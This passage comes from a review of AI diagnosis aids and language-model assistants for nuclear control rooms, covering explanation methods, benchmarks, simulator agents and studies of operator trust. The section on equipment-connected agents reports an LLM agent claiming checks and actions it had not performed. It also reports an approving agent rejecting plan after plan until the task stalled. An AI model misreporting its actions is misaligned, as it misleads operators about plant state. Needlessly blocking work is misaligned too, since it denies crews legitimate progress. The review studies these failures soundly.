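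Because an AI model's reasons may not match what operators know, Shin and colleagues keep only the reasons that fit a model of how mass and energy flow through the plant, and show these on a plant map. This should make the explanation easier to understand, but it can also hide signs that the diagnosis is unreliable. If the software diagnosed a leak mainly from an unrelated turbine reading, the filter could remove that reading and leave only the few sensible ones. Their method also drops evidence against the diagnosis, such as the absence of a rise in radiation. Developers should check the unfiltered reasons before approving the AI model, and the screen could show how much of the output the remaining reasons account for.

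To test whether an explanation is faithful, a developer can remove the signals it ranks highest and compare the effect with that of removing other signals at random. In the invented example, restoring radiation to normal cuts the score by 0.75 and restoring level cuts it by only 0.15, which agrees with the ranking. The developer can also scramble the model's learned numbers. If the explanation hardly changes, it was not describing what the model had learned. Checking whether the reasons hold in the plant requires simulated events whose causes the developer already knows.

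A faulty sensor can lead to a faithful explanation of a wrong diagnosis. If the radiation monitor drifts upwards while nothing is leaking, the aid gives a leak a score of 0.60 and attributes the whole rise of 0.55 to radiation. The explanation correctly describes the model's calculation, but the actual radiation never rose. The developer should inject faults into every sensor, as the Argonne team did with one, including slow drifts, frozen readings and added noise. Each test should record whether the diagnosis changes and whether anything on the screen would lead an operator to suspect the sensor.

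A model can also give confident output for events that were not in its training data. Many classifiers divide a total score of 1 among the faults they were trained on, so they still classify an unknown fault as one of these. Najar and Wang's classifier, for example, can only output a small, medium or large pipe break, and has no category for an unbroken pipe.

In 2023, Walker and colleagues measured this overconfidence in models that predicted the temperature of a pump motor. They trained the models on readings in which the water's temperature difference was 15 °F or less, then tested them on 972 readings above that. Each prediction came with a range that should have contained the true value 95 per cent of the time. The ranges from a random forest, a common type of model, contained the true value 43 per cent of the time for readings close to the training data and 4 per cent of the time for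 the most distant readings. Another model's ranges almost always contained the true value for readings far from the training data, but were too wide to be useful.

They recommend warning users when readings lie far from the training data. VIPER has such a warning, but it flagged every set of readings in the four published test cases as unusual, including the healthy one, so users would soon learn to ignore it. The laboratory also tried a detector trained only on healthy readings, which found some blockages but none of the diffuser faults.

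The developer of the tube leak aid can test for this by withholding whole types of event from training. For example, the aid could learn every fault except a leak elsewhere in the primary circuit, and the developer could then simulate that leak. A good result would be a low score for every known cause, or a message that the readings match none of them. A score of 0.95 for a tube leak would be a serious failure, especially with a tidy explanation beside it. Shin and Lee's *An Approach to Establishing Operator Trust Through an Explainable Diagnostic Model* uses explanations to show operators how far they can trust a diagnosis, so that they can judge when the model is wrong. Explanations used this way need the same test, because they are most useful for the events the developers left out.

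### What users have judged

Najar and Wang conclude that their model's transparency establishes operators' trust, but they measured only accuracy and tested no operators. Dave and colleagues showed that PRO-AID could find and describe one fault, but did not measure whether the description helped anyone.

VIPER has had more feedback from users, although few of them worked in a control room. At a 2023 conference on nuclear instrumentation, 32 people saw a simplified version and filled in a survey. Twenty-eight agreed that the chart of important signals made them more comfortable with the recommendation, and the other four were neutral. Only seven said they would trust the software over their own conclusion if the two differed. Walker and colleagues acknowledge that the group probably did not include the maintenance staff they designed VIPER for.

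In 2024, the team demonstrated VIPER at a booth to employees of the company that runs Salem, for two to five minutes at a time. Of the 22 who commented on unnecessary information, 17 said there was none. Others asked for vibration readings, normal limits and the time left before a failure. Visitors to a booth have little reason to object to extra information, since they do not have to read it while alarms are sounding. At least three control room operators gave detailed feedback, but none of the visitors operated the software.

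Seven people with some experience of nuclear maintenance then spent 30 to 60 minutes with it in a remote session, while a researcher clicked for them. Most understood the menus and tabs, but most found the check boxes confusing. These studies helped the team improve the screen. Walker and colleagues say it is still an open question whether seeing the diagnosis helps people make decisions, and they propose an experiment comparing decisions made with and without it.

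## Language-model assistants for operators

An operator can ask an assistant built on a language model any question they can put into words, whereas a diagnosis aid answers only one. During the tube leak, an operator could ask for the entry conditions of a procedure, the last hour of charging flow or past faults on a level sensor. PRO-AID uses a language model only to describe a finished diagnosis, but these assistants often use the model to work out the answer as well.

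### How an assistant produces an answer

A language model has no access to the plant's current state, and its training probably did not include the plant's own procedures. Other software has to supply both whenever an operator asks a question. Supplying the procedures this way is called retrieval-augmented generation.

The software first cuts the procedures and manuals into short passages. When a question arrives, it searches for passages that match. Some systems compare meanings, by turning each passage into a list of numbers so that passages on similar subjects have similar lists. Others compare words and give rare ones more weight. One common formula for a word's weight is:

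weight = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

N is the number of passages in the library and n is the number that contain the word. In an invented library of 2,000 passages, "pressuriser" appears in 400 and has a weight of 1.6, while "drift" appears in 5 and has a weight of 5.9. A question that includes "drift" will quickly bring up the passages on faulty sensors, but an operator who does not yet suspect the sensor has no reason to use the word.

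The software also reads the plant's instruments and labels each value. It combines the readings, the passages, the question and some standing instructions into one text, called the prompt. The model writes a reply, and the software displays it with links to the sources for the reply.

| Step | How it could fail during the tube leak |
|---|---|
| The operator asks | The question assumes that the level is falling, when only sensor A is |
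| The software searches | It finds an old revision, or a step without the procedure's entry conditions |
| The software reads the instruments | It reads only sensor A, or uses values several minutes old |
| The software builds the prompt | The passages are too long, so it cuts off a warning at the end |
| The model writes the answer | It invents a limit, or applies a full-power rule at half power |
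| The software adds links | A link leads to a real page that does not support the sentence |

If each of these six steps went right 97 per cent of the time, independently of the others, only 83 per cent of answers would be free of error.

### A wrong answer with a genuine source

In the invented plant, sensor A is reading low and no tube is leaking. An operator types that pressuriser level is down and charging flow is up, and asks what to do. The search finds the tube leak procedure, which mentions both signs. The assistant replies that a steam generator tube is leaking and that the level is 53 per cent instead of the normal 55. Citing step 4 of the procedure, it recommends that the crew raise charging flow to restore the level.

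Step 4 does tell the crew to restore the level, and sensor A does read 53 per cent. An operator who follows the link will find the quoted words and may think the answer has been verified. But the entry conditions, on an earlier page, include a rise in radiation that has not happened. Sensors B and C read 61 per cent, and their readings are rising. At the current rate, the crew has 2 hours 35 minutes before an automatic shutdown. If the extra charging doubled that rate, they would have less than 1 hour 20 minutes.

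Operators can use the link to check the procedure's instructions, but not whether the procedure applies. A developer could make the error easier to catch by retrieving the entry conditions with every step and supplying all three level readings. An ordinary program could then compare the readings and check whether the entry conditions are met, so neither check would depend on how the model words its answer.

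### The licensing examination benchmark

*Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (Hwang, Lee and Alam, 2026) tested a language model on 14 papers from the Generic Fundamentals Examination. Candidates for a US operator's licence had to pass this examination until the NRC discontinued it in March 2022. The papers, seven for pressurised-water reactors and seven for boiling-water reactors, contained 697 usable questions on components, reactor theory and thermodynamics, each with four possible answers. The pass mark was 80 per cent, with no rounding up.

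Hwang and colleagues used Gemma 4 31B-IT, a model that anyone can download and that can read diagrams as well as text. They chose a model that runs on one workstation without a network connection because utilities are often not allowed to send plant documents to outside servers.

They tried two ways of improving its answers. The first searched seven volumes of Department of Energy training handbooks and added the four best passages to each prompt. The second was further training (fine-tuning) on 3,577 other examination questions with worked explanations written by a stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash. They also compared fixed-length passages with passages that followed the handbooks' sections.

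| Training | Search | Correct answers | Papers passed (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | None | 51.9% | 0 |
| None added | Fixed-length passages | 62.3% | 0 |
| None added | Whole sections | 64.6% | 0 |
| Fine-tuned | None | 75.6% | 4 |
| Fine-tuned | Fixed-length passages | 79.8% | 8 |
| Fine-tuned | Whole sections | 77.6% | 5 |
| Fine-tuned with passages in the examples | Fixed-length passages | 77.5% | 5 |
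| Fine-tuned with passages in the examples | Whole sections | 75.5% | 4 |

Eight passes out of 14 is about what luck would produce at this level. A candidate with an 80 per cent chance of answering each question correctly would pass slightly more than half of all 50-question papers. To pass 99 papers in 100, a candidate would need a chance of about 90 per cent on each question. Hwang and colleagues say the best version approaches the operators' standard but does not reliably reach it.

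Fine-tuning raised the model's score more than search did. Searching fixed-length passages added 10.3 percentage points to the original model's score but only 4.2 to the fine-tuned model's. Searching whole sections worked slightly better than searching fixed-length passages before fine-tuning and slightly worse after it. A plant that retrains its model should therefore test the search again.

The best version answered 82.5 per cent of text-only questions correctly, but 68.4 per cent of the 136 questions with a figure. The search supplied only text, so it could not help the model read a diagram. The model is likely to make more mistakes on an operator's question about a piping diagram than on questions overall. However, the figure questions also covered a different mix of subjects, which may explain some of the gap.

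Another kind of error appeared on one boiling water reactor exam, where the original model scored 3.7 points below its own average and the best version scored 11.3 points below its own. Hwang and colleagues infer that the training questions had neglected some of the exam's subjects. An operator using the model would have no warning that it was weak on those subjects.

The benchmark did not measure how often the model invented facts, and it gave full marks for correct answers reached by faulty reasoning. Hwang and colleagues tested only one model and did not include the strongest commercial models of late 2026, some of which might score much higher.

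### What the examination leaves out

This examination is only one part of licensing for human candidates, who must also pass a written examination about their own plant and an operating test. The general papers do not cover emergency procedures or technical specifications, the plant's formal operating limits.

An examination question also gives all the relevant facts accurately, and one of its four options is right. Hwang and colleagues searched with the question and all four options, so the search terms always included the words of the correct answer. In the control room, the operator's question may be based on a false reading, as it is with sensor A, and a crew that has not thought of a sensor fault cannot include it in the search terms.

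The plant also changes while the assistant is writing, so a recommendation based on readings from two minutes ago may be wrong by the time an operator reads it aloud to the supervisor, especially if another operator has since adjusted the charging flow. The supervisor will hear the recommendation without its assumptions unless the operator stops to explain the question and the readings behind it.

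Examinations don't measure the time an operator needs to check an assistant's answers. If an operator takes four minutes to find a procedure step by hand, an assistant that finds it at once saves three minutes if the answer takes one minute to check. If the operator also has to compare sensors and confirm the entry conditions, checking may take all four minutes, but the assistant's examination mark would be the same.

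### Assistants connected to equipment

*An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (Lim, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a Texas A&M University facility where researchers connected GPT-4o to three piping loops with electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel. Each prompt combined live readings with forecasts from a digital twin. The paper reproduces one full exchange, in which a user asked about raising the power of the idle facility.

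The model gave sensible general advice, such as watching the temperature limits and moving the control rod gradually. It also confidently repeated the digital twin's incorrect forecast of 5.33 kW of heating, because it had no other source for that number. The true requirement was 5.00 kW.

A worse mistake was that the model treated a forecast as a description of how the loops should look now. It compared the cold, idle loops with the temperatures that the twin had forecast for after the power increase. Its reply described the primary loop as having "insufficient heat generation" and suggested that heat was not passing properly to the secondary loop. The numbers were accurate, but nothing was wrong with the equipment. The loops were cold because nobody had turned the power up yet. An operator who believed the reply might have searched for a fault in a working heat exchanger.

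Lim and colleagues write that the assistant gave detailed guidance, including power increases of 5 per cent with 30-second pauses, but its published reply contains no such steps. They also write that the plain-language interface reduces cognitive load, but they report no trial with operators that measured it.

The same university has other projects of this kind, including AROMA-GPT. Texas A&M Engineering's *Accelerating nuclear engineering research with AI* (2026) describes RADIANT-LLM, which searches nuclear documents for engineers and could help reactor builders with licensing.

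The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute has let language models operate a simulated small reactor. *Large language model agent for nuclear reactor operation assistance* (Lee, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that helps with various tasks in the simulator, and *LLM-Based Integrated Control Agent System for Nuclear Reactor* (Lee, Kim and Yu, 2025) describes an earlier version. The model writes the name of a function and its input values, and an ordinary program then moves the control rods or changes the power setting.

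The earlier agent and a person each brought the reactor up to 8 per cent power ten times, and the agent was 7.15 per cent faster. The paper does not say whether the person was a licensed operator. In another test, the agent asked for approval before each step of a procedure but sometimes reported checks and changes it had not made. It carried them out only after the user noticed they were missing and told it to try again.

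That agent relied on a separate model to diagnose faults, and this model correctly classified a healthy reactor as healthy 98.42 per cent of the time. If the model ran once a minute and its errors were unrelated, it would report a fault in a healthy plant about 23 times a day.

Cha, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Single-Agent and Multi-Agent LLM Systems for Nuclear Reactor Control*, used a longer task, shutting down and restarting the simulated reactor in 26 steps with 66 actions. They ran it 100 times with a single GPT-4o agent and 100 times with a team of three, in which one agent had to approve the plan before another carried it out. The single agent's completion rate was 66.12 per cent and the team's was 78.46 per cent. Cha and colleagues define this rate as the share of successful runs, but a share of 100 runs would be a whole-number percentage, so the figures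 are more likely averages of how much of the task each run completed.

The single agent often failed because it lost track of limits it had retrieved from the procedure earlier in the run. The approving agent caught some bad plans, but sometimes rejected one plan after another until the task stalled. Cha and colleagues compare this approval to crew members checking each other's work. The comparison is weak because all three agents ran on the same model and may make the same mistakes, whereas a shift technical advisor has separate training and judgement.

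The Texas experiment and this Korean one both used GPT-4o, the Korean one in a version from August 2024. Newer models might lose fewer limits and report fewer imaginary actions, but someone would have to repeat the tests to find out. *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (Lee, Roy and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller model trained to propose control rod movements, again only in simulation and without sensor faults. Jin and Bang at UNIST are developing an assistant for a very small reactor, described in *Operator Assistance Framework for Heat Pipe Cooled Microreactor using Domain-Specific Language Model* (2026).

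None of these publications reports a test with licensed operators, and no such test of a language-model assistant appears to have been published. There are therefore no measurements of whether an assistant helps a crew diagnose a fault sooner, or how often a crew would follow a wrong answer.

### Where an assistant could help

The best argument for an assistant is that plants have far more text than anyone can search during an event. In the invented plant, a technician reported the drifting level sensor a week earlier. An operator who asked for recent reports on the pressuriser level sensors could have that report in seconds and read it in less than a minute. The report would point the crew towards the right cause. If the search returned nothing useful, it would waste little of their time.

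Yang Liu, who worked on the Texas testbed, makes this argument for document search. Texas A&M Engineering quotes him as saying that "you just need to verify". This is reasonable when an engineer can open the document and compare it with the answer, but a diagnosis is harder to verify because the crew has to repeat part of the analysis.

An operator can also request data in plain language without knowing which screen holds it. If the operator asked for the past hour of readings from the three level sensors, the assistant would produce a graph that shows sensor A diverging from the other two. The evidence comes from the instruments, and the model only has to choose the right signals. It could still plot the wrong ones, so the graph should show the sensor names.

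The risk grows when the assistant interprets what it finds. *Application of Signal Detection Theory in Evaluating Trust of Information* calls invented answers a major threat to using language models in nuclear power, and warns that people may misuse unreliable models or neglect reliable ones. Operators also lose time phrasing questions. When ten alarms are sounding, a display that already compares the level sensors may help the crew more than an assistant that compares them only when someone thinks to ask.

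### Designing one for the control room

A developer can limit the assistant to a fixed list of questions, such as which procedures have all their entry conditions met or which sensors disagree. Testing 20 questions in 50 simulated plant states makes 1,000 cases, few enough to repeat after every software update. Such testing can't cover every open-ended question, so a fixed list is better suited to abnormal events. Open-ended questions are suitable for searching manuals and past reports, because the operator can read the source before acting.

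The assistant should copy procedure steps word for word, with the revision number and entry conditions, because a paraphrase can drop a "not" or change a limit. A program can compare the displayed text with the approved procedure and block any text that differs. The model's own sentences should look different from procedure text on the screen, so that nobody reads one aloud as if it came from the procedure.

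Many developers also adjust a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. Hwang and colleagues set it to zero, so the same prompt should produce the same answer. The Texas and Korean teams used 0.3, which allows some variation. Zero is the better choice for a control room, although two operators who phrase a question differently may still get different answers.

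A language model's uncertainty is hard to display. If the model writes that it is 90 per cent sure, it has generated that figure in the same way as the rest of its text, and operators can't know whether the figure is reliable until the developer has compared such figures with how often the model is right. If the model names the sensors that disagree, the operator can check them.

The assistant also needs to refuse when its search finds nothing relevant. *Pre-Execution Dual-Gate Verification and Dynamic Procedure Reconfiguration for LLM Agent System* (Kim, Baek and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that checks whether each proposed action is possible and safe before the software carries it out. If an action fails, the software looks in the manuals for another, and if they contain nothing suitable, the language model writes one itself instead of refusing. An operator must approve the revised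 plan, which then goes through the checks again. Even so, there is no written procedure to compare the model's invented steps with. The design worked as intended in three constructed scenarios, too few to show how often a bad step would get through.

With a real crew, it would be safer for the assistant to report that no approved procedure covers the situation and show the closest passages it found. Refusing too often makes the assistant useless, so developers should count both the questions it answers when it should refuse and those it refuses when it should answer.

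If an assistant can operate equipment, its own report that an action is complete should never count as confirmation, because it may report checks it never made, as the Korean agent did. A separate program should read the valve position or flow from the plant and display that reading instead.

Besides the plant readings and the model version, the log should record each question, the passages in the prompt, the document versions, the answer, and whether anyone opened the source. After the false tube leak, investigators could see from this log that the software had sent the model only one of the three level readings. If the log held only the answer and its citation to step 4, they might conclude that the crew had just followed the procedure.

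## Getting operators to rely on the AI when it is right and question it when it is wrong

A diagnosis aid or an assistant will give some wrong answers, however well its developer tests it. Operators need to accept the right answers and catch the wrong ones. Increasing their trust in the software helps only with the first task, because people who trust it more also accept more of its wrong answers.

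### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

John Lee and Katrina See defined trust in 2004 as an attitude: a person who trusts automation expects it to help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose by depending on it. Trustworthiness is a property of the system that includes its reliability and does not depend on anyone's opinion of it. Reliance is the operator's behavior, which does not always match their trust. An operator who distrusts the aid may still follow it because ten alarms are sounding and there is no time to check. Another may trust it and still wait for the chemists' sample because the procedure requires one.

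According to Lee and See, people base their trust in an aid on its performance (such as how often it has been right so far), its process (how it reaches its answers) and its purpose (why its developers built it). An operator who knows that the aid compares water flowing in with water flowing out has a reason to doubt it when a flow meter fails, even if it has never been wrong before.

Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir's 2015 model divides trust into three layers by source. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, which varies with culture, age and personality. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as task difficulty and the operator's workload and self-confidence. Learned trust comes from what the operator has heard about the system before using it and then from using it. A designer can do little about dispositional trust, but the interface affects situational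 trust, and training and daily use shape learned trust.

Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthiness and Trust*, reviewed 41 human factors papers for Idaho National Laboratory to find out what might influence trust in AI at nuclear plants. They sorted 21 under trustworthiness, nine under the system's performance, six under perceived risk and five under operator skill. These counts don't measure how strongly each factor affects trust.

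Findings conflict on how risk affects people's use of automation. When the stakes were high, people in some studies relied on it more, or took longer to verify its answers and were more accurate, while people in other studies used it less. Yamani and colleagues say nobody has yet studied how the risks of nuclear operation affect trust in language models, so a designer cannot assume that a serious event will make a crew more careful with the software.

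The review also quotes an equation from Stanton and Jensen in which trust depends on the user's general readiness to trust and on how trustworthy the system appears to that user in that context, rather than how trustworthy it actually is. A fluent explanation can therefore raise trust without making the system's diagnoses more accurate.

### Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance

Automation bias means following automated advice without enough checking, or missing what the automation does not flag. In the running example, a crew makes the first error if it starts the leak procedure without comparing the level sensors, and the second if it overlooks a rising radiation reading because the aid has displayed nothing. The opposite error, often called disuse, is ignoring good advice.

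Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire, but the answers do not show whether crews follow the aid when it is wrong or reject it when it is right. To find out, a designer has to compare how crews responded to each diagnosis with whether it was right. For example, if crews in a simulator receive 200 diagnoses and 94 per cent are right, the designer can count how many of the 188 right diagnoses they rejected and how many of the 12 wrong ones they accepted.

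| | Crew accepts | Crew rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid is right | 180 | 8 | 188 |
| Aid is wrong | 9 | 3 | 12 |

Over-reliance = wrong advice accepted ÷ all wrong advice = 9 ÷ 12 = 75%

Under-reliance = right advice rejected ÷ all right advice = 8 ÷ 188 = 4.3%

These invented crews accepted three-quarters of the aid's wrong answers, although their overall acceptance rate of 94.5 per cent almost equalled its accuracy and could look like good calibration. They rejected eight right answers and only three wrong ones, so they would have made fewer errors by accepting everything.

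Their checking was still worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer loses much more time than rejecting a right one. In the earlier example of a recommended procedure, a right answer saved 15 minutes and a wrong one lost 180. Rejecting eight right answers therefore gave up 120 minutes, while catching three wrong ones saved 540. The designer should report the two rates separately and weight each by its consequences before combining them.

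A count of over-reliance also includes mistakes that the crew would have made anyway. To identify these, the designer can record each crew's diagnosis before the aid displays its own. If the crews began with the right cause in eight of the 12 cases and gave it up in five, the aid misled them in five of those eight. In the four cases where they began with the wrong cause, they had already made the same mistake as the aid, which then confirmed it. An interface that makes people slower to change their minds might help in the five cases where the aid misled the crew, but it would not help in these four.

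Twelve wrong answers are also too few for a precise estimate. By a standard calculation, nine acceptances out of 12 are compatible with a true acceptance rate from about 43 to 95 per cent. Adding more wrong answers would narrow the range, but crews would soon notice that the aid was often wrong and check it more than they would in the plant.

### Why most warnings of a rare fault are false

Suppose the aid detects 99 per cent of leaks and wrongly reports a leak in 1 per cent of the plant states that have none. If it checks 100,000 states and one in 1,000 has a leak, it detects 99 of the 100 leaks. It also raises 999 false warnings among the other 99,900 states. Only 99 of its 1,098 warnings, or about 9 per cent, are right.

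This is the base-rate problem. The base rate is how common the fault is among the states the aid checks, before anyone considers its answer. The general formula is:

chance that a warning is right = d × b ÷ [d × b + f × (1 − b)]

Here b is the base rate, d is the share of leaks the aid detects, and f is the share of leak-free states in which it reports a leak.

| Chance of a leak before the aid's warning | Chance of a leak after it |
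|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 92% |
| 50% | 99% |

The software is the same in every row. If other alarms already indicate a 50 per cent chance of a leak, the software's warning is right 99 per cent of the time. On a quiet night shift, the same warning is probably false, so an operator who doubts it is not trusting the software too little.

Nearly every simulator session contains a fault, so operators who learn to use the aid there will mostly see warnings that are right. They may then trust it just as much in a plant where only one warning in 11 is right. After a few months of false warnings, operators may instead dismiss the aid during an event in which it is very likely correct. One accuracy figure cannot describe both situations, so operators need to know how likely a warning is to be right in each.

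The 99 per cent figure assumes that the aid gives false warnings at the same rate whether or not there are alarms suggesting a leak. A faulty sensor would make this assumption wrong, because the same alarms also make a sensor fault more likely, and the aid may mistake a sensor fault for a leak far more often than it gives a false warning in a healthy plant. Suppose half of the events with these alarms are leaks and half are sensor faults, and the aid wrongly reports a leak in 40 per cent of the sensor faults. Its warning is then right only 71 per cent of the time. The developer has to measure false warnings both in normal operation and during events that crews are likely to confuse with a leak.

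These figures suggest that the aid should change what it displays as evidence builds. If above-normal charging flow is the only abnormal sign, the aid could show this in a silent message and prompt the operator to compare the level sensors. It would name a tube leak only after evidence from another source, such as a radiation alarm or the chemists' sample. A second warning that the aid calculates from the same readings is not new evidence, because a drifting sensor would cause both warnings.

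Crews who wait for other alarms lose the aid's main benefit, which is spotting a small leak before anything else does. If each warning leads to a five-minute comparison of sensors, crews spend about 50 minutes on false warnings for every leak they find early. That may be worthwhile, but shutting down the plant after each warning would clearly not be. An early warning can therefore justify a quick check even when it is probably false.

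### Do explanations improve reliance?

An explanation improves reliance if it helps people accept more of the right advice without accepting more of the wrong, or reject more of the wrong advice without rejecting more of the right. If people accept more of both, the explanation has only made the software more persuasive. Average performance can hide this, because people who accept everything will score well on a test in which most of the advice is right.

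Some of the most favourable evidence for explanations comes from experiments on diagnosing spacecraft faults. In *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025) divided 30 people into three groups, which used an AI agent with high, medium or low accuracy. Each person completed one session with explanations and one without. They performed better with explanations, as measured by how many faults they diagnosed correctly and how long they took. They also reported more trust, confidence and situation awareness.

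The agent's accuracy affected participants' performance, workload and confidence, but had no significant effect on their trust. Explanations did raise trust, and this combination is worrying for a control room. With about ten people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in trust, so it does not prove that people ignored the agent's accuracy. It does show why a higher trust score is not evidence of better calibration.

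*Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026) reports a second experiment, in which an agent called Daphne gave diagnoses with varying uncertainty. Participants had a basic explanation in one session, with the likelihood of a diagnosis in words, and a detailed one in the other, with numerical likelihoods and detailed justifications. They did worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, but the detailed explanations helped most in those cases. For the tube leak, this favours giving operators more detail when a sensor fault is almost as likely as a leak, and less when the evidence is clear. The experiment changed the numbers and the justifications together, so a designer cannot tell which of them helped.

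Daphne helped experienced users less. Eight crews of four people, including engineers and pilots, each spent 45 days in HERA, a NASA habitat that imitates a spacecraft. Starlust's *AI assistant may help astronauts solve emergencies in space* reports that Daphne did not significantly change how quickly the crews resolved faults, although it had in earlier tests with students. Daniel Selva, who also worked on both explanation experiments, attributes part of the difference to the crews' training and experience. Licensed operators resemble these crews more than they resemble students, but the result reflects the whole assistant, not just its explanations.

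The type of explanation may also matter. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) compared several types with 286 participants, and its results favoured counterfactual ("what if") explanations. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human-Autonomy Teaming Task*, Boyer, Robinson and colleagues (2026) compared types in a simulator with changing conditions, which is closer to a control room than a set of still images is. They measured performance, workload, trust, situation awareness and preference. Preference needs a separate measure because people may like an explanation that doesn't improve their decisions.

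### When explanations make wrong advice more convincing

Medical studies offer more direct evidence about wrong advice. In one set of experiments, 623 lay people judged whether moles were cancerous and 153 primary care doctors listed possible diagnoses for skin conditions, all using images and help from AI. The AI gave its prediction and confidence, either alone or with similar images, a heat map of the important areas or an explanation from a language model.

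According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026), every type of explanation made the lay people more accurate, largely because they deferred to the AI. The language model's explanations raised their confidence even when the AI was wrong. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* adds that the lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing. The doctors were better at resisting wrong advice, and did best when they saw only the AI's prediction.

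A vague explanation of a tube leak might be "several primary-circuit parameters are consistent with leakage". This would be true whether the tube was leaking or a sensor was faulty, and an operator could not show it to be false. "Level sensor A has fallen to 53 per cent" is less impressive, but the operator can compare it with sensors B and C. Designers should prefer explanations that operators could find to be wrong by checking the control boards.

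The doctors' results are encouraging for licensed crews, but the two groups did different tasks, so expertise may not explain the whole difference between them. Doctors can also look at the skin in the image themselves. The researchers found that people outperformed the AI when images contained unusual features or irrelevant marks, which a doctor can see and discount. An operator has only the instruments, and a faulty instrument can mislead both the crew and the AI.

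Doctors can value AI explanations highly and still miss errors with those explanations in front of them. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 physicians, 88 per cent of whom agreed that AI should explain its diagnosis. The physicians gave the best ratings to a written report combined with a box around the relevant part of the image. Yet across all the types of explanation, half of the participants trusted false diagnoses. That figure does not show whether the explanations increased misplaced trust, because that would require a comparison with the same false diagnoses unexplained.

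Results are mixed in smaller studies and on other tasks. In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians’ Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024), more explanation did not always improve trust or diagnosis among 28 clinicians working on breast cancer. *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) reports that explanations improved performance in manufacturing and medical tasks. Explanations suit the inspection of products and images because the AI can point to a suspected defect and the person can look at it directly.

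*Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload* (Apak, 2026) studied industrial operators, but its evidence is too weak to use, including as support for a vendor's control room product. Three operators of a car factory's press line handled the same four simulated faults twice, once with bare error codes and once with a display that added causes, confidence cues and recommended actions. Apak concludes that the second type of display gave more balanced trust and better situation awareness, but reports no scores. The operators could also have recognised the faults when they saw them again.

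Explanations can also fail because people seldom look at them. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, experts who worked with a software agent said that explanations were useful but seldom asked for one, mainly because they felt short of time. When they did ask, it was usually because the agent disagreed with their first decision. A crew that wrongly agrees with the aid would have no disagreement to prompt a request, which is another reason to keep the sensor comparison always on display.

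Together, these experiments support the claim that explanations can help with uncertain diagnoses when people have the time and the means to check them, but not the broader claim that explanations improve reliance. None of these experiments tested licensed reactor operators, and the Halden experiments on transparency did not measure how often crews accepted wrong diagnoses.

### Showing confidence

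Displaying the aid's confidence is the easiest remedy because most classifiers already produce a score. But that score can be badly wrong if the developer trained the model on simulated faults, because faults are much rarer in a real plant than in the training data.

Suppose half of the developer's examples were leaks, and 95 per cent of the examples that scored 95 per cent were leaks. The odds of a leak at that score are 19 to 1. In a plant where one state in 1,000 is a leak, the developer has to multiply those odds by 1/999, which gives a chance of about 1.9 per cent. An operator who reads the original score would think a leak was nearly certain, when the warning is almost certainly false. The developer can correct the score with an estimate of the real base rate, but has to revise that estimate when other alarms sound.

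*Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* tested a better way of producing the score, though in an image-sorting task far from a control room. Participants worked once with each of two equally accurate classifiers. One used its ordinary probability, and the other had learned to assess when it was likely to fail. The researchers expected the second to gain more trust and to reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance, because it could ask for help when needed. Higher trust in an equally accurate classifier is no benefit in itself, so only the effects on reliance would justify such a display in a control room.

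Idaho National Laboratory has been studying how to display confidence in a language model's answers. In June 2025, Yamani and colleagues were running experiments on whether colour-coding affects people's behaviour, trust and eye movements, and extending them to compare university students with laboratory employees. Their review gives no results, so designers cannot use it to decide whether to use colour-coding or which colours to choose.

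Eye movements are a good measure of whether operators still check the source once a sentence turns green. If they stop looking at it, they are relying on the colour instead of using it to guide their checks. Colour also hides the reason for the doubt. An amber "tube leak" could mean that the sensors disagree, that the event is unlike the training data or that two causes fit equally well, and each calls for a different response. With a few words such as "level sensors disagree", the crew would know what to do next.

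### Asking for the operators' diagnosis first

The designer can instead hold back the aid's diagnosis until the crew has made its own. In the skin study, people relied more on the AI if they saw explanations before making their own assessment, and both lay people and doctors did worse when wrong advice came first. HospiMedica reports that the findings support interfaces that have users commit to a first hypothesis.

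This would fit the way crews already work. After comparing the readings, the supervisor would state the likely cause aloud and an operator would enter it. The aid would then show its own answer. Disagreement between the two answers would give the crew a reason to look further, as it did for the experts who worked with the software agent.

Agreement is harder to interpret. If the crew and the aid both relied on level sensor A, their agreement does not confirm the diagnosis. The screen could prompt the operator to enter the reading that best supports the diagnosis, then show when the aid used the same one. People may defend a cause they have stated in front of colleagues, so having operators state their diagnosis can increase under-reliance while it reduces over-reliance.

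Suppose again that the AI is wrong in 6 per cent of diagnoses and that each wrong procedure loses 180 minutes. With these invented values, wrong answers lose crews up to 10.8 minutes per diagnosis on average. If having crews commit to a cause takes two minutes, it must stop them from accepting about a further 19 per cent of the wrong answers to save as much time as it takes. If it also makes them reject another 5 per cent of the right answers, losing 15 minutes each time, the figure rises to about 25 per cent.

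The delay is acceptable during a small leak, but during a burst tube the crew should not have to fill in a form before it sees a warning. The aid could display the alert and the trip margin immediately in every event, and hold back only the suspected cause.

### Showing rival causes

A single answer invites the crew to accept or reject it. Two answers with the evidence for each give the crew something to compare:

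| | Steam generator tube leak | Level sensor A reading low |
|---|---|---|
| Supports it | Level down on A, charging flow up | A disagrees with B and C, charging flow up |
| Counts against it | No clear rise in radiation; B and C rising | Nothing so far |
| Check that would settle it | Samples from the steam generators | Switch the controller to sensor B |

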